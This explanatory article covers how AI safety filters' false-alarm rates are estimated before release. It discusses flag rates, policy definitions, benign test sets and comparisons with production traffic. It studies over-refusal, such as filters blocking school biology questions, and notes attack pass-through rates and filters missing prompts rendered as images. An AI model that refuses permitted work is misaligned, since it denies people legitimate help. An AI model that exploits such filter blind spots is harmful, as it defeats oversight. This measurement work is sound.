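# Estimating the False Alarm Cost of AI Safety Filters Before Deployment

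## What counts as a false alarm, and why it must be estimated early

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually screen them with automatic safety filters. A safety filter, also called a guard or a safety classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads what a user asks, what the main model answers, or both. It can stop the exchange when the content looks dangerous, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or working code for breaking into a network. Every filter misses some dangerous requests and flags some harmless ones. A harmless request that the filter flags is a false alarm, or false positive. Before releasing a product, developers need to know how common false alarms will be, even though no real user has typed anything into it yet.

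### From a score to a block

A filter produces a score, usually a probability that the text is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter flags anything that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and raises more false alarms.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, which they built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One filter checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, scoring it again after every token (a word or part of one). If the score ever crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A thousand-token answer therefore gives the filter a thousand chances to raise an alarm.

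Newer systems work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that uses the main model's internal computations and needs very little extra compute. The probe sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines the final decision. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Only the final decision should count as a flag, because escalation alone can't deny the user an answer.

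A harmless request that a filter flags is a false alarm, whatever the system does next, though some responses disrupt the user much more than others. The system may block the request with a refusal or an error message. It may instead hand the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, most interfaces send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The system may also require a person to review the request. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, and that users might have to review flagged actions themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

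### Four outcomes and four rates

Every request is either harmful or benign, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. The table shows invented counts for a million requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,798 | 997,202 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of it:

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.
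- The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the filter flags: 1,998 / 999,000 = 0.2%.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that the filter flags: 2,798 / 1,000,000 = 0.28%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 800 / 2,798 = 28.6%.

This filter correctly allows 99.8% of benign requests, but about seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the 0.2% of benign requests it flags still outnumber the harmful requests it catches.

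On live traffic, the flag rate is the easy number to get, since it needs no judgement about any request. It is not the false-positive rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

flag rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

which in the example is 0.1% × 80% + 99.9% × 0.2% = 0.28%. The flag rate is a weighted average of *d* and *f*, so for any filter that flags harmful requests more often than benign ones, it overstates the false-positive rate. By how much depends on the base rate, which is usually unknown. Take a flag rate of 0.05%. If 2 requests in 10,000 are harmful and the filter catches them all, the false-positive rate is 0.03%. If 5 in 10,000 are harmful and the filter catches them all, it is zero. The flag rate can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with benign users. If attackers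 double the number of harmful requests in the example to 2,000 in a million, the flag rate climbs from 0.28% to 0.36% while the false-positive rate stays where it was.

A developer with live traffic can close most of this gap by having people read only the flagged requests. In the example, they would find 1,998 benign requests among the 2,798 flagged. Dividing by all one million requests gives 0.1998%, which is close to the true 0.2% because nearly all traffic is benign. The reviewers would not see the 200 harmful requests that the filter missed. A developer can't use this method before release, because there are no flagged requests to read.

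Published figures often blur the distinction. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, including any harmful ones. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The error matters little here because the flag rate is roughly an upper bound on the false-positive rate. It would matter more in a domain where a large share of flagged requests are real attacks.

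### Refusals that come from the model

"Refusal rate" is also ambiguous because developers train the main model itself to decline dangerous requests, so a user who gets a refusal may not know whether the model or a filter produced it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists both training to refuse harmful cyber requests and monitoring that can stop activity.

Anyone who runs the system can easily separate the two sources. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a typical filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. An evaluator can count exact matches of that message as the filter's blocks and any other refusals as the model's. No request falls into both groups, because the model never answers a request that the filter has blocked.

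There are two sensible ways to state a filter's contribution to refusals: its false-positive rate and the increase in refusals it causes. Suppose a model without a filter refuses 6 of 1,000 benign requests. A filter then flags 5 of the 1,000, including 2 that the model would have refused anyway. The filter's false-positive rate is 0.5%, but it adds only 3 refusals, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. The whole system refuses 9 requests, or 0.9%. All three numbers are correct, and a press release could give any of them as the refusal rate.

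The often-quoted figure of 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues is of the last type. They ran 5,000 conversations, sampled at random from the traffic of Anthropic's chat product Claude.ai, through the model with and without the filter. The share of refusals was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filter, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic described the rise at the time as not statistically significant. The United Nations University later reported it as roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged. That version treats the increase in refusals as a false alarm rate, replaces conversations with queries, and assumes that all the sampled traffic was legitimate.

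Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop from the first system to its successor has a similar weakness. The figure comes from comparing a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, measured on conversations, with a 0.05% flag rate, measured on queries. Cunningham and colleagues also list a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is only about a third.

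The reverse mistake is to treat the model's own refusals as the product's. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign test prompts through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran those tests without its production filters, so the figures don't measure the filters' false alarms.

### What the policy means to allow

The table above assumes that requests can be sorted into harmful and benign, which depends on a written policy. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. For measuring a filter, a request counts as benign if the policy is meant to allow it, regardless of the user's intentions.

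The cybersecurity policy that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows how far the two can come apart. It has four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
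| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow |

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. When the filter blocks a penetration tester, it stops honest work but also follows the policy. The system card for Fable 5.1 acknowledges a similar case, in which the filter blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers rely on such searches more than defenders do, although some people have innocent reasons for them.

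The third row of the table needs more explanation. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its filters to trigger on a band of requests that it knows are likely benign, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful ones do, and an attacker who finds a small gap in the filter may only get requests from the margin through. However, the model also refuses reasonable requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

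To the user, a blocked request in the margin is plainly a false alarm, but the developer intended to block it. Anthropic's documents do not settle whether it counts. The cybersecurity policy describes false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", which includes the margin. The system card describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which, read literally, excludes anything the company chose to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both meanings on one page, describing false positives as cases where the filter fires on out-of-scope content and also as the predictable result of launching with almost all biology blocked on purpose.

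A filter's false-positive rate can depend entirely on which requests count as benign. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%, including a question about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Every blocked question came from biology, chemistry, medicine or virology, and Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to a weaker model. If the launch policy covered all four subjects, only the other 60 questions (mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security) were benign in the policy's sense, and the filter blocked none of those. The same run therefore gives a false-positive rate of 36% or 0%, depending on the definition. The higher rate reflects what a biology teacher would have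 experienced, while the lower one measures how closely the filter followed the policy, at least on these questions. Readers need to know which definition a published rate uses, so a developer ought to say whether its rate includes harmless requests that the filter is meant to block.

Policies also change. Two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter to specify in detail which benign uses to allow, and retrained the filter on the new rules. A question about a lab result that the filter was meant to block in June would have been a false alarm if blocked in August. False alarm rates from before and after such a change are comparable only if both sets of requests are classified under the same version of the policy.

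### Requests, conversations, sessions and users

A false alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of queries, while Sharma and colleagues' 0.38 points is a share of conversations, each of which may contain many queries. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic said that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session is one continuous stretch of use, and it can contain hundreds of requests when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. A developer could also count the share of users who get at least one false alarm in a week, which is probably closer to what customers complain about.

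A per-request false alarm rate can't be converted to a per-session rate without knowing how the alarms cluster. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one session of 20 requests, and the filter raises false alarms on 40 requests, or 0.2% of the total. If the alarms fall in 40 different sessions, 4% of sessions are affected. If they all fall on two biology teachers whose every request sets off the filter, only 0.2% of sessions are affected, but those two people cannot use the product at all.

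### Setting the threshold without users

The filter has to work from the first day, so the developer must set the threshold before release. Sharma and colleagues designed an early prototype and set its thresholds to favour robustness against attacks, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. That rate was acceptable for an exercise in which volunteers tried to break the filter, but it would have been unworkable in a product.

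Those researchers had an existing product whose traffic they could sample, but they still set the thresholds of their improved system on stand-in data, including WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Past traffic is a weaker guide for a new model because nobody knows yet who will use it, what they will ask about, or whether they will type single questions or leave it running on a task overnight.

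The mix of subjects in users' requests matters most when a filter's false alarm rate varies widely between subjects. In the anonymous test of Fable 5, the filter blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology and none of the 15 from high-school mathematics. If a product had those two rates and no false alarms on anything else, and one request in a hundred was school biology, about 1% of requests would trigger false alarms. If a tutoring company signed up and the share of biology requests rose to one in ten, the rate would rise to about 10% with the same filter and threshold. Before release, the developer has to guess that share or take it from a collection of requests that other people wrote for other purposes.

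## The benign test sets used in place of real users

Developers who have no users yet can get benign requests in four ways. They can have a language model write them from a list of topics that the policy permits. They can use an over-refusal benchmark, whose prompts look dangerous but are harmless. They can reuse a task set, a collection of questions or instructions for training or testing models on something other than safety, such as arithmetic. Or they can use published logs of real people's requests to other chatbots.

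The choice of benign test set can change a filter's measured false alarm rate more than a hundredfold. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, found that the open filter WildGuard flagged 0.57% of the prompts in one task set. Zhang and colleagues ran the same filter on 100 deliberately hard benign prompts, and it blocked 78 of them.

### Where the requests come from

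| Test set | Released | Size | Origin of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 2023 | 250 safe prompts | Researchers wrote them by hand |
| OR-Bench | 2024 | 80,000 prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000 | A language model rewrote harmful requests |
| AlpacaEval | 2023 | 805 instructions | Earlier collections of instructions |
| Dolly | 2023 | About 15,000 instructions | Employees of the software company Databricks |
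| GSM8K | 2021 | About 8,500 problems | Paid writers of school mathematics problems |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2023 | 1 million conversations | Visitors to a chatbot demo and a chatbot comparison site |
| WildChat | 2024 | About 1 million conversations | Users of a free ChatGPT service |

Task sets are easy to obtain and almost entirely harmless, so they are good for catching gross errors. If a filter flags a noticeable share of GSM8K's word problems, something is badly wrong with it. But few of these prompts are close to the subjects a filter is meant to screen. A filter could flag nothing in GSM8K and still block every question about viruses. Dolly is more varied, and includes open questions, summaries and brainstorming, but people wrote its prompts to train a model, not to solve problems of their own.

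XSTest goes to the other extreme, with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Some use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others sound sensitive but aren't, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that XSTest had already become too easy for recent models, and that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its 250 safe prompts properly. They also report that random samples from standard datasets provoke very few refusals, so they built a much larger benchmark designed to provoke them. Before release, a developer doesn't know how many users will ask questions like these, so a false alarm rate on XSTest or OR-Bench can't be converted directly into an expected number of false alarms.

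Chat logs are the only kind of test set here made up of real users' requests. The research group LMSYS collected a million conversations between April and August 2023 from a demo of its Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models. Researchers at Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. Neither set of users is a random sample of a future product's customers. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena want to find out what a model can do or to make it misbehave. People who know that researchers will publish their conversations have a reason to leave out medical or business matters. Because the logs date from 2023 and 2024, they also contain few of the long automated tasks that people now give to agents.

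The logs also mix benign and harmful requests. LMSYS kept the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, so a developer who runs a filter on the raw logs can measure only its overall flag rate. To measure the false alarm rate, the developer has to remove the harmful requests first.

A developer can have a model write requests from a list of permitted topics, such as the permitted half of Anthropic's constitution, so that each request's label is set before the request is written. The developer asks for many requests on each topic, varies the style and language, and has another model check the results. SingProbe used a similar method to make training data. For each category of risk, one model wrote harmful prompts, and a better-behaved model wrote benign counterparts on the same subject with much of the same vocabulary. A third model, which had written none of the prompts, then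 labelled them all again, and any prompt whose new label disagreed with the intended one was discarded.

The weakness of this method is that each topic's share of the test set depends on the list rather than on real usage. If the model writes 100 requests on each of forty topics, school chemistry makes up 2.5% of the test set, whether it accounts for 10% or 0.1% of real users' requests. The test also can't reveal a legitimate use that the policy's authors forgot, because nobody asked the model to write about it.

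### How OR-Bench turns harmful requests into harmless ones

Cui and colleagues began with ten categories of content that models often refuse, including violence, privacy and self-harm. They asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with relatively few safety restrictions, to write harmful requests, because a model like GPT-4 would decline. They asked for 20 at a time because the model repeated itself when they asked for 50. They collected 2,000 of these seed requests per category before removing duplicates.

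Mixtral then rewrote each seed as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal, for a maximum of 10 × 2,000 × 5 = 100,000 candidates. The first attempts were poor. One kept a request about stealing a car but set it in a film, and another asked for bomb-making steps that comply with the law. The researchers changed the instructions to forbid fictional framing and explicit safety words such as "legal" and "safe", and added five good examples. One of the better rewrites turned a seed about killing a person into a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

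The new instructions did not fully work, because some of the prompts are phrased in ways that many real users seem unlikely to use. Among the prompts that Cui and colleagues present as more diverse and complex than XSTest's, one asks for help accessing restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner", and another asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area "safely and legally".

Some rewrites were still harmful, so GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each explained and then judged every prompt, and a majority vote decided which were safe. The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it was overly conservative and agreed less often with the others. Mistral 7B, a model without safety moderation, then answered the prompts that were voted harmful, and the judges checked its answers. If an answer was safe, its prompt was added to the benign set.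 This step keeps harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but it could also let in a harmful request that Mistral happened to answer badly.

The benign set contains about 80,000 prompts. Its hard subset consists of roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

A set selected this way is bound to produce high refusal rates. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no separate filter, refused 49% of the full set and 57% of the hard subset. Claude 2.1 refused 73% and 99.8%, respectively. Cui and colleagues call the full set a better indicator of normal use, but it is still far from normal use because every prompt in it began as a harmful request.

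### How model-written requests differ from real ones

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared requests written by models with requests from real people in search, question answering and customer service. They show how much stand-in requests can differ from real ones, though they did not measure false alarms from safety filters.

Length is the most obvious difference. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 in which a model played the customer. The median length of the customer's text was 19 words in real conversations and 111 in simulated ones, and the median number of user turns was three and six, respectively. About a quarter of the real customers sent only one message, while about a quarter of the simulated ones reached the simulator's limit of eight turns.

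*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found a similar gap in questions for a system that answers students. The model-written questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' own. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that human search queries tended to be shorter, in a much smaller comparison of 51 human and 31 model-written queries.

However, model-written requests aren't always longer than real ones. In *RouteNator* (2025), the real search queries had a mean of 7 words and a median of 4, and queries a model generated from a single prompt were shorter on average and less varied. Even when average lengths are similar, the distribution of lengths can differ. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared three synthetic sets with 1,000 real queries sent to a Danish question-answering system. The synthetic set of keyword queries had a mean length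 of 6.5 words, close to the real mean of 7.0, but 8.8% of the real queries were a single word, against 0.2% of the synthetic ones. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences.

The topics differ too. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the model-written ones. The academic calendar accounted for another 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the model-written ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes measuring such gaps with the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of one set that would have to change category to match the other. For the model-written questions, these two topics alone put that share at (27.0 − 8.3) + 7.5 = 26.2% or more.

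Writing more questions wouldn't have fixed the difference in topics between the synthetic and real sets, because the model kept writing the same mixture. The synthetic set already had 1,851 questions, far more than the real set, and the difference remained when the researchers cut the synthetic set to a similar size.

These differences could raise or lower the measured false alarm rate. A one-word query such as "ricin" gives the filter no context, while a model-written query on the same topic will often mention a toxicology class. But a filter that scores every message has more chances to raise a false alarm in a six-turn conversation than in a three-turn one.

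### One filter, nine results

Three papers from 2026 give very different false alarm rates for filters on benign prompts. Min, Lee and colleagues report in *HE-Guardrail* that Llama Guard flagged 1.37% of AlpacaEval prompts and 2.20% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that reads both text and images, blocked 76% of hard OR-Bench prompts as text and 81% as images. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives average rates between 0.02% and 0.65% for 18 filter configurations on five task sets.

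These figures can't be used to rank the filters because the test sets also differ. But all three teams tested Llama Guard 3 8B, an open filter from Meta, so the sets can be compared using the same filter.

| Benign test set | Share that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.00% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
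| MBPP (programming) | 0.00% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.05% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.25% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 1.37% (11 of 805) | Min and colleagues |
| OR-Bench, ordinary sample | 1% (1 of 100) | Zhang and colleagues |
| OR-Bench, 1,000 prompts | 2.20% (22 of 1,000) | Min and colleagues |
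| OR-Bench, hard subset | 10% (10 of 100) | Zhang and colleagues |

The same filter's false alarm rate ranges from zero to one in ten across the test sets. It generally raises more alarms the more a set's prompts resemble harmful requests. Small differences in the table mean little, because a single prompt in a sample of 100 changes the rate by one percentage point and each team had its own set-up. Min and colleagues, for example, ran the filter on encrypted text, although their encrypted filters matched the decisions of the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time.

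Other filters vary even more. WildGuard blocked 78 hard prompts and 13 of the 100 prompts in the ordinary OR-Bench sample. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 14 in the ordinary sample. Zhang and colleagues call that sample ordinary benign traffic, but given how Cui and colleagues made OR-Bench, it is ordinary only in comparison with the hard subset. Because block rates on their two benign sets differ by a factor of six, Zhang and colleagues claim only the general pattern and not the rates.

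Two filters can rank differently from one test set to another. In the SingProbe results, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged fewer Dolly prompts than WildGuard (0.37% against 0.57%) but more OpenBookQA prompts (2.86% against 1.02%). An average over several sets can hide this, and it depends on which sets are included. The SingProbe average gives equal weight to five sets, and almost every filter scores zero on three of them. Llama Guard's average is therefore 0.06%, about a quarter of its rate on Dolly.

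A low false alarm rate doesn't show that a filter is good. In tests by Min and colleagues, JBShield flagged one of 1,805 benign prompts, GradSafe flagged three, and Llama Guard flagged 33. But JBShield let through an average of 77% of attacks and GradSafe 62%, compared with 39% for Llama Guard. In a more extreme case, Zhang and colleagues turned 200 benign and 100 harmful prompts into images. WildGuard and Llama Guard read only text, so the images never reached them and they flagged none of the prompts.

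### Cleaning a set with the filter under test

Raw chat logs contain harmful requests, and the easiest way to remove them is to run a safety filter and delete whatever it flags. If a developer then tests the same filter at the same threshold on what remains, the filter's false-positive rate will be zero, because the developer has already deleted every benign request it flagged.

Cleaning the set with a different filter biases the estimate less, but some bias will remain if the two filters make similar mistakes. Suppose filters A and B each raise 100 false alarms on 10,000 benign prompts, and 60 of those prompts are flagged by both. After the developer cleans the set with A, 9,900 prompts remain and B flags 40 of them. B's measured false-positive rate is then 0.40%, although its real rate is 1%.

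In July 2024, WildChat's maintainers removed from its public version all conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool or Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had flagged as toxic. They kept the full set available with restricted access. A filter that makes the same mistakes as those two tools will look better on the public version than on the original traffic. The SingProbe team's rule of discarding prompts with disputed labels could have a similar effect in a test set, since those prompts are likely to include many that filters get wrong.

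Cui and colleagues acknowledge that OR-Bench may favour the models they used as judges, but they expect the effect to be small. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three judges and still refused 88% of the hard subset. Either the other two judges had outvoted it, or it refused prompts it had judged harmless. Neither can happen when a single filter cleans its own test set, because no other judge can outvote it and it blocks exactly the prompts it judges harmful.

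A better method is to have people read whatever the cleaning filter flags and delete only the requests that the policy forbids. If the filter flags 1% of a set of 100,000 conversations, people need to read only 1,000.

### Harmful requests left in the set

Harmful requests left in a supposedly benign set cause the opposite error, an overestimate, because the evaluator counts a false alarm each time the filter correctly flags one. SingProbe calls its rates "apparent" because nobody has exhaustively checked the five task sets for unsafe content. The true rates may be slightly lower.

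At rates this low, a few prompts can noticeably change the result. If the team ran all of Dolly's roughly 15,000 prompts, Llama Guard's 0.25% rate amounts to fewer than 40 flags. One person could read those prompts in an hour and count how many were flagged correctly.

OR-Bench has a larger problem, which is that some of its supposedly safe prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues compared the panel of models that screened the prompts with expert labels, and found that it passed 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If a tenth of the candidate prompts were harmful, which they say is an overestimate, 1.8% of the final set would be harmful. A perfect filter would flag those prompts and so appear to have a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Min and colleagues measured a rate of 2.20% for Llama Guard, which is not much higher, so a good part of it could be correct flags.

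The hard subset may well have a higher share of harmful prompts mislabelled as safe. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting prompts that several models refuse tends to select the mislabelled ones too. On the same pessimistic assumption, the full set would contain about 1,450 harmful prompts, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. WildGuard blocks 78 of every 100 hard prompts, and some of those blocks may be correct because the prompts are in fact harmful.

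Even a correctly labelled test set reflects someone else's definition of harm. OR-Bench's judges, for example, applied the benchmark's own guidelines. Under the launch policy for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could have intended a flag on one of OpenBookQA's school biology questions. A developer therefore has to relabel a borrowed set under its own rules before using it.

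## How well test-set rates have predicted rates on real traffic

Developers can check a pre-release estimate directly by running the same filter at the same threshold on the benign test set and later on live traffic. If the two rates are close, the test set represented live traffic well. Few developers have published both rates. The clearest cases come from Anthropic, which set the thresholds of several filters on WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, and then reported how often those filters refused requests from its own customers.

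### Anthropic's first filters

The filter that Sharma and colleagues tested on Claude.ai traffic in 2025 covered only chemical weapons. It had one threshold for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on benign requests.

| Benign test set | Limit |
|---|---|
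| WildChat, conversations with several turns | 0.5 percentage points more refusals than without the filter |
| WildChat, single questions | 5% refused in total |
| OR-Bench | 5 percentage points more refusals than without the filter |

On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, just inside the strictest limit. The limits were too loose for this to count as a good forecast. A filter that added anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points on WildChat would have met the first limit, and the other two limits were ten times higher. Almost any production increase below 5 points would have been consistent with at least one of them. The production figure is also rough, because it rests on a difference of only 19 conversations.

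The same paper also reports production refusal rates for two filters with a wider policy, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues later applied their improved method to the same policy. They wrote a much longer list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied data. The new filter refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and let fewer attacks through than the prototype.

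Neither the 44% figure nor the 1.74% figure has a test-set rate for the same filter to compare it with, so we can't tell whether a test set would have predicted either. The rate does seem to depend heavily on the policy, since the improved method produced a rate of 1.74% under the wide policy and an increase of 0.38 percentage points under the narrow one. One figure is a rate and the other is an increase, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A developer who widens a filter's policy will therefore probably need a new estimate.

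### Filters set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler and much stricter rule. For most of their filters, they set the threshold so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat. They then reported a production refusal rate for each of four systems, all covering the same four kinds of weapons as the 2025 prototype.

| System | Model it protected | Setting on WildChat | Share of production traffic refused |
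|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer (the 2025 design) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% for the second stage used alone | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | 0.050% |

The first two rows are the best published evidence on this question. The WildChat test set predicted one refusal in 1,000 requests. On production traffic, the first system refused about one request in 1,370 and the second about one in 2,630, so the test set overestimated the refusal rate by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. Errors of this size are acceptable for a developer deciding whether a filter is fit to release.

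The two systems also had the same setting on WildChat, but their production rates differed almost twofold, so the developer could not have predicted both production rates by dividing the WildChat rates by a fixed number. The cause of the difference is unclear. The filters work differently, and they protected different models, whose customers may ask about different things. Both systems also read the model's answers, so a model that writes longer or more technical answers could trigger more alarms on the same questions. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model hardly affects their comparison of how well the systems resist attacks, but that argument doesn't carry over to refusals of ordinary users.

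The cascade is harder to interpret because it refused an exchange only if both stages flagged it. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, and only the second could refuse. On WildChat, the whole cascade must have refused 0.1% or less, possibly much less, so the true gap between test set and production is smaller than it appears in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test-set rate for the final system to compare with its rate on real traffic. They set all the filters in their experiments with probes to 0.1% on WildChat and may have done the same with the final system, but they don't say so. They measured its rate of 0.050% on real traffic over a month of shadow deployment, in which a developer records a filter's decisions without acting on them. According to a caption elsewhere in the paper, the production rates come from the first week after deployment, so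 the last column of the table may mix different kinds of measurement.

Every rate in that table is a flag rate, so it includes correct refusals of harmful requests. This may partly explain why the test-set rates were higher than the rates on real traffic. People using a free chatbot in 2023 may well have asked for help with weapons more often than people using Claude in 2025, but nobody has published the counts needed to check this.

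In the original paper, the 0.38% from 2025 is an increase over the model's own refusals, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures, although Cunningham and colleagues call it the earlier system's refusal rate.

A better comparison is between the 1.74% from 2025 and the 0.073% from 2026, since both filters had the older two-part design and covered the same kinds of weapons. The production rate fell by a factor of 24. Over the same period, Anthropic replaced limits of between 0.5 points and 5% with a single setting of 0.1%. The researchers also retrained the filters, so the drop can't be attributed to the stricter setting alone. Still, production refusals fell sharply when Anthropic allowed fewer refusals on the test set, as they should if the test set is a useful proxy for real traffic.

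### Partial evidence from Uber and Google

Uber has published something close to a matched pair of false alarm rates, one from a test set and one from real traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the company's customer-facing agents. A language model reads each message along with a description of the agent's purpose, and blocks anything outside that purpose. A false alarm here is a legitimate request that the filter mistakes for an attack or an off-topic message.

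The researchers built a test set of about 2,000 messages for four fictional assistants, which handled office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Models wrote many of them, templates produced others, and some came from an existing benchmark. The filter wrongly blocked about 3.7% of the legitimate messages. The researchers also ran the same underlying model on three sets of benign queries chosen to represent the traffic of one real Uber agent. It blocked none of the most frequent queries, 1% of a random sample and 1% of a larger collection.

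The stand-in data again gave the higher rate, but the agents were different, and so were the descriptions of what the model should allow. An agent with a clearly defined job might get few false alarms on any test set. The result is consistent with the Anthropic pairs but adds little to the evidence from them.

Pal and colleagues also tried smaller models, and the block rate of the smallest varied widely between samples. It blocked 51% of the most frequent queries, 33% of the random sample and 47% of the larger collection, although all three sets were meant to represent the same agent's traffic. If the random sample was drawn from all requests, it is the only one of the three that estimates the share of requests a filter would block. A list of the most frequent queries leaves out rare ones, and a collection built for variety overrepresents them. With the model that Uber chose, the three rates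 were almost the same, so the choice of sample would have made no visible difference.

A test set of short requests may also fail to predict false alarms on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured false alarms separately on ordinary short requests, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and random traffic with very long inputs. They did not train the probes on long inputs, because that takes far more computing power, or use long inputs to set thresholds. The measurement on long inputs therefore tested whether a probe that worked on short requests also worked on long ones.

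Test-set rates have often failed to predict rates on real traffic. The attention probe, an existing design, raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and the researchers designed new probes partly to fix this. A developer who had tested the attention probe only on short requests would have released it with too low an estimate of its false alarm rate. The Anthropic and Uber estimates were too high instead, but underestimates from short test inputs matter more as people give models whole documents and code repositories.

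Inputs on Claude.ai were already long in early 2025. To estimate computing requirements, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges and found a mean input of about 19,300 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. A few people pasting in very long documents may account for most of that mean. None of the Anthropic figures separates long inputs from short ones, so a filter could have been too strict on long documents and slightly too lenient elsewhere, and the average would still have looked right.

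The short requests that Kramár and colleagues used combine real user traffic, stripped of personal details, with questions from capability tests and prompts that people or models wrote for other purposes. A single rate on this mixture can't show whether the rate on the artificial part would have predicted the rate on the real part. Publishing the two rates separately would take a developer almost no work and would provide the kind of paired test-set and real-traffic results that are missing.

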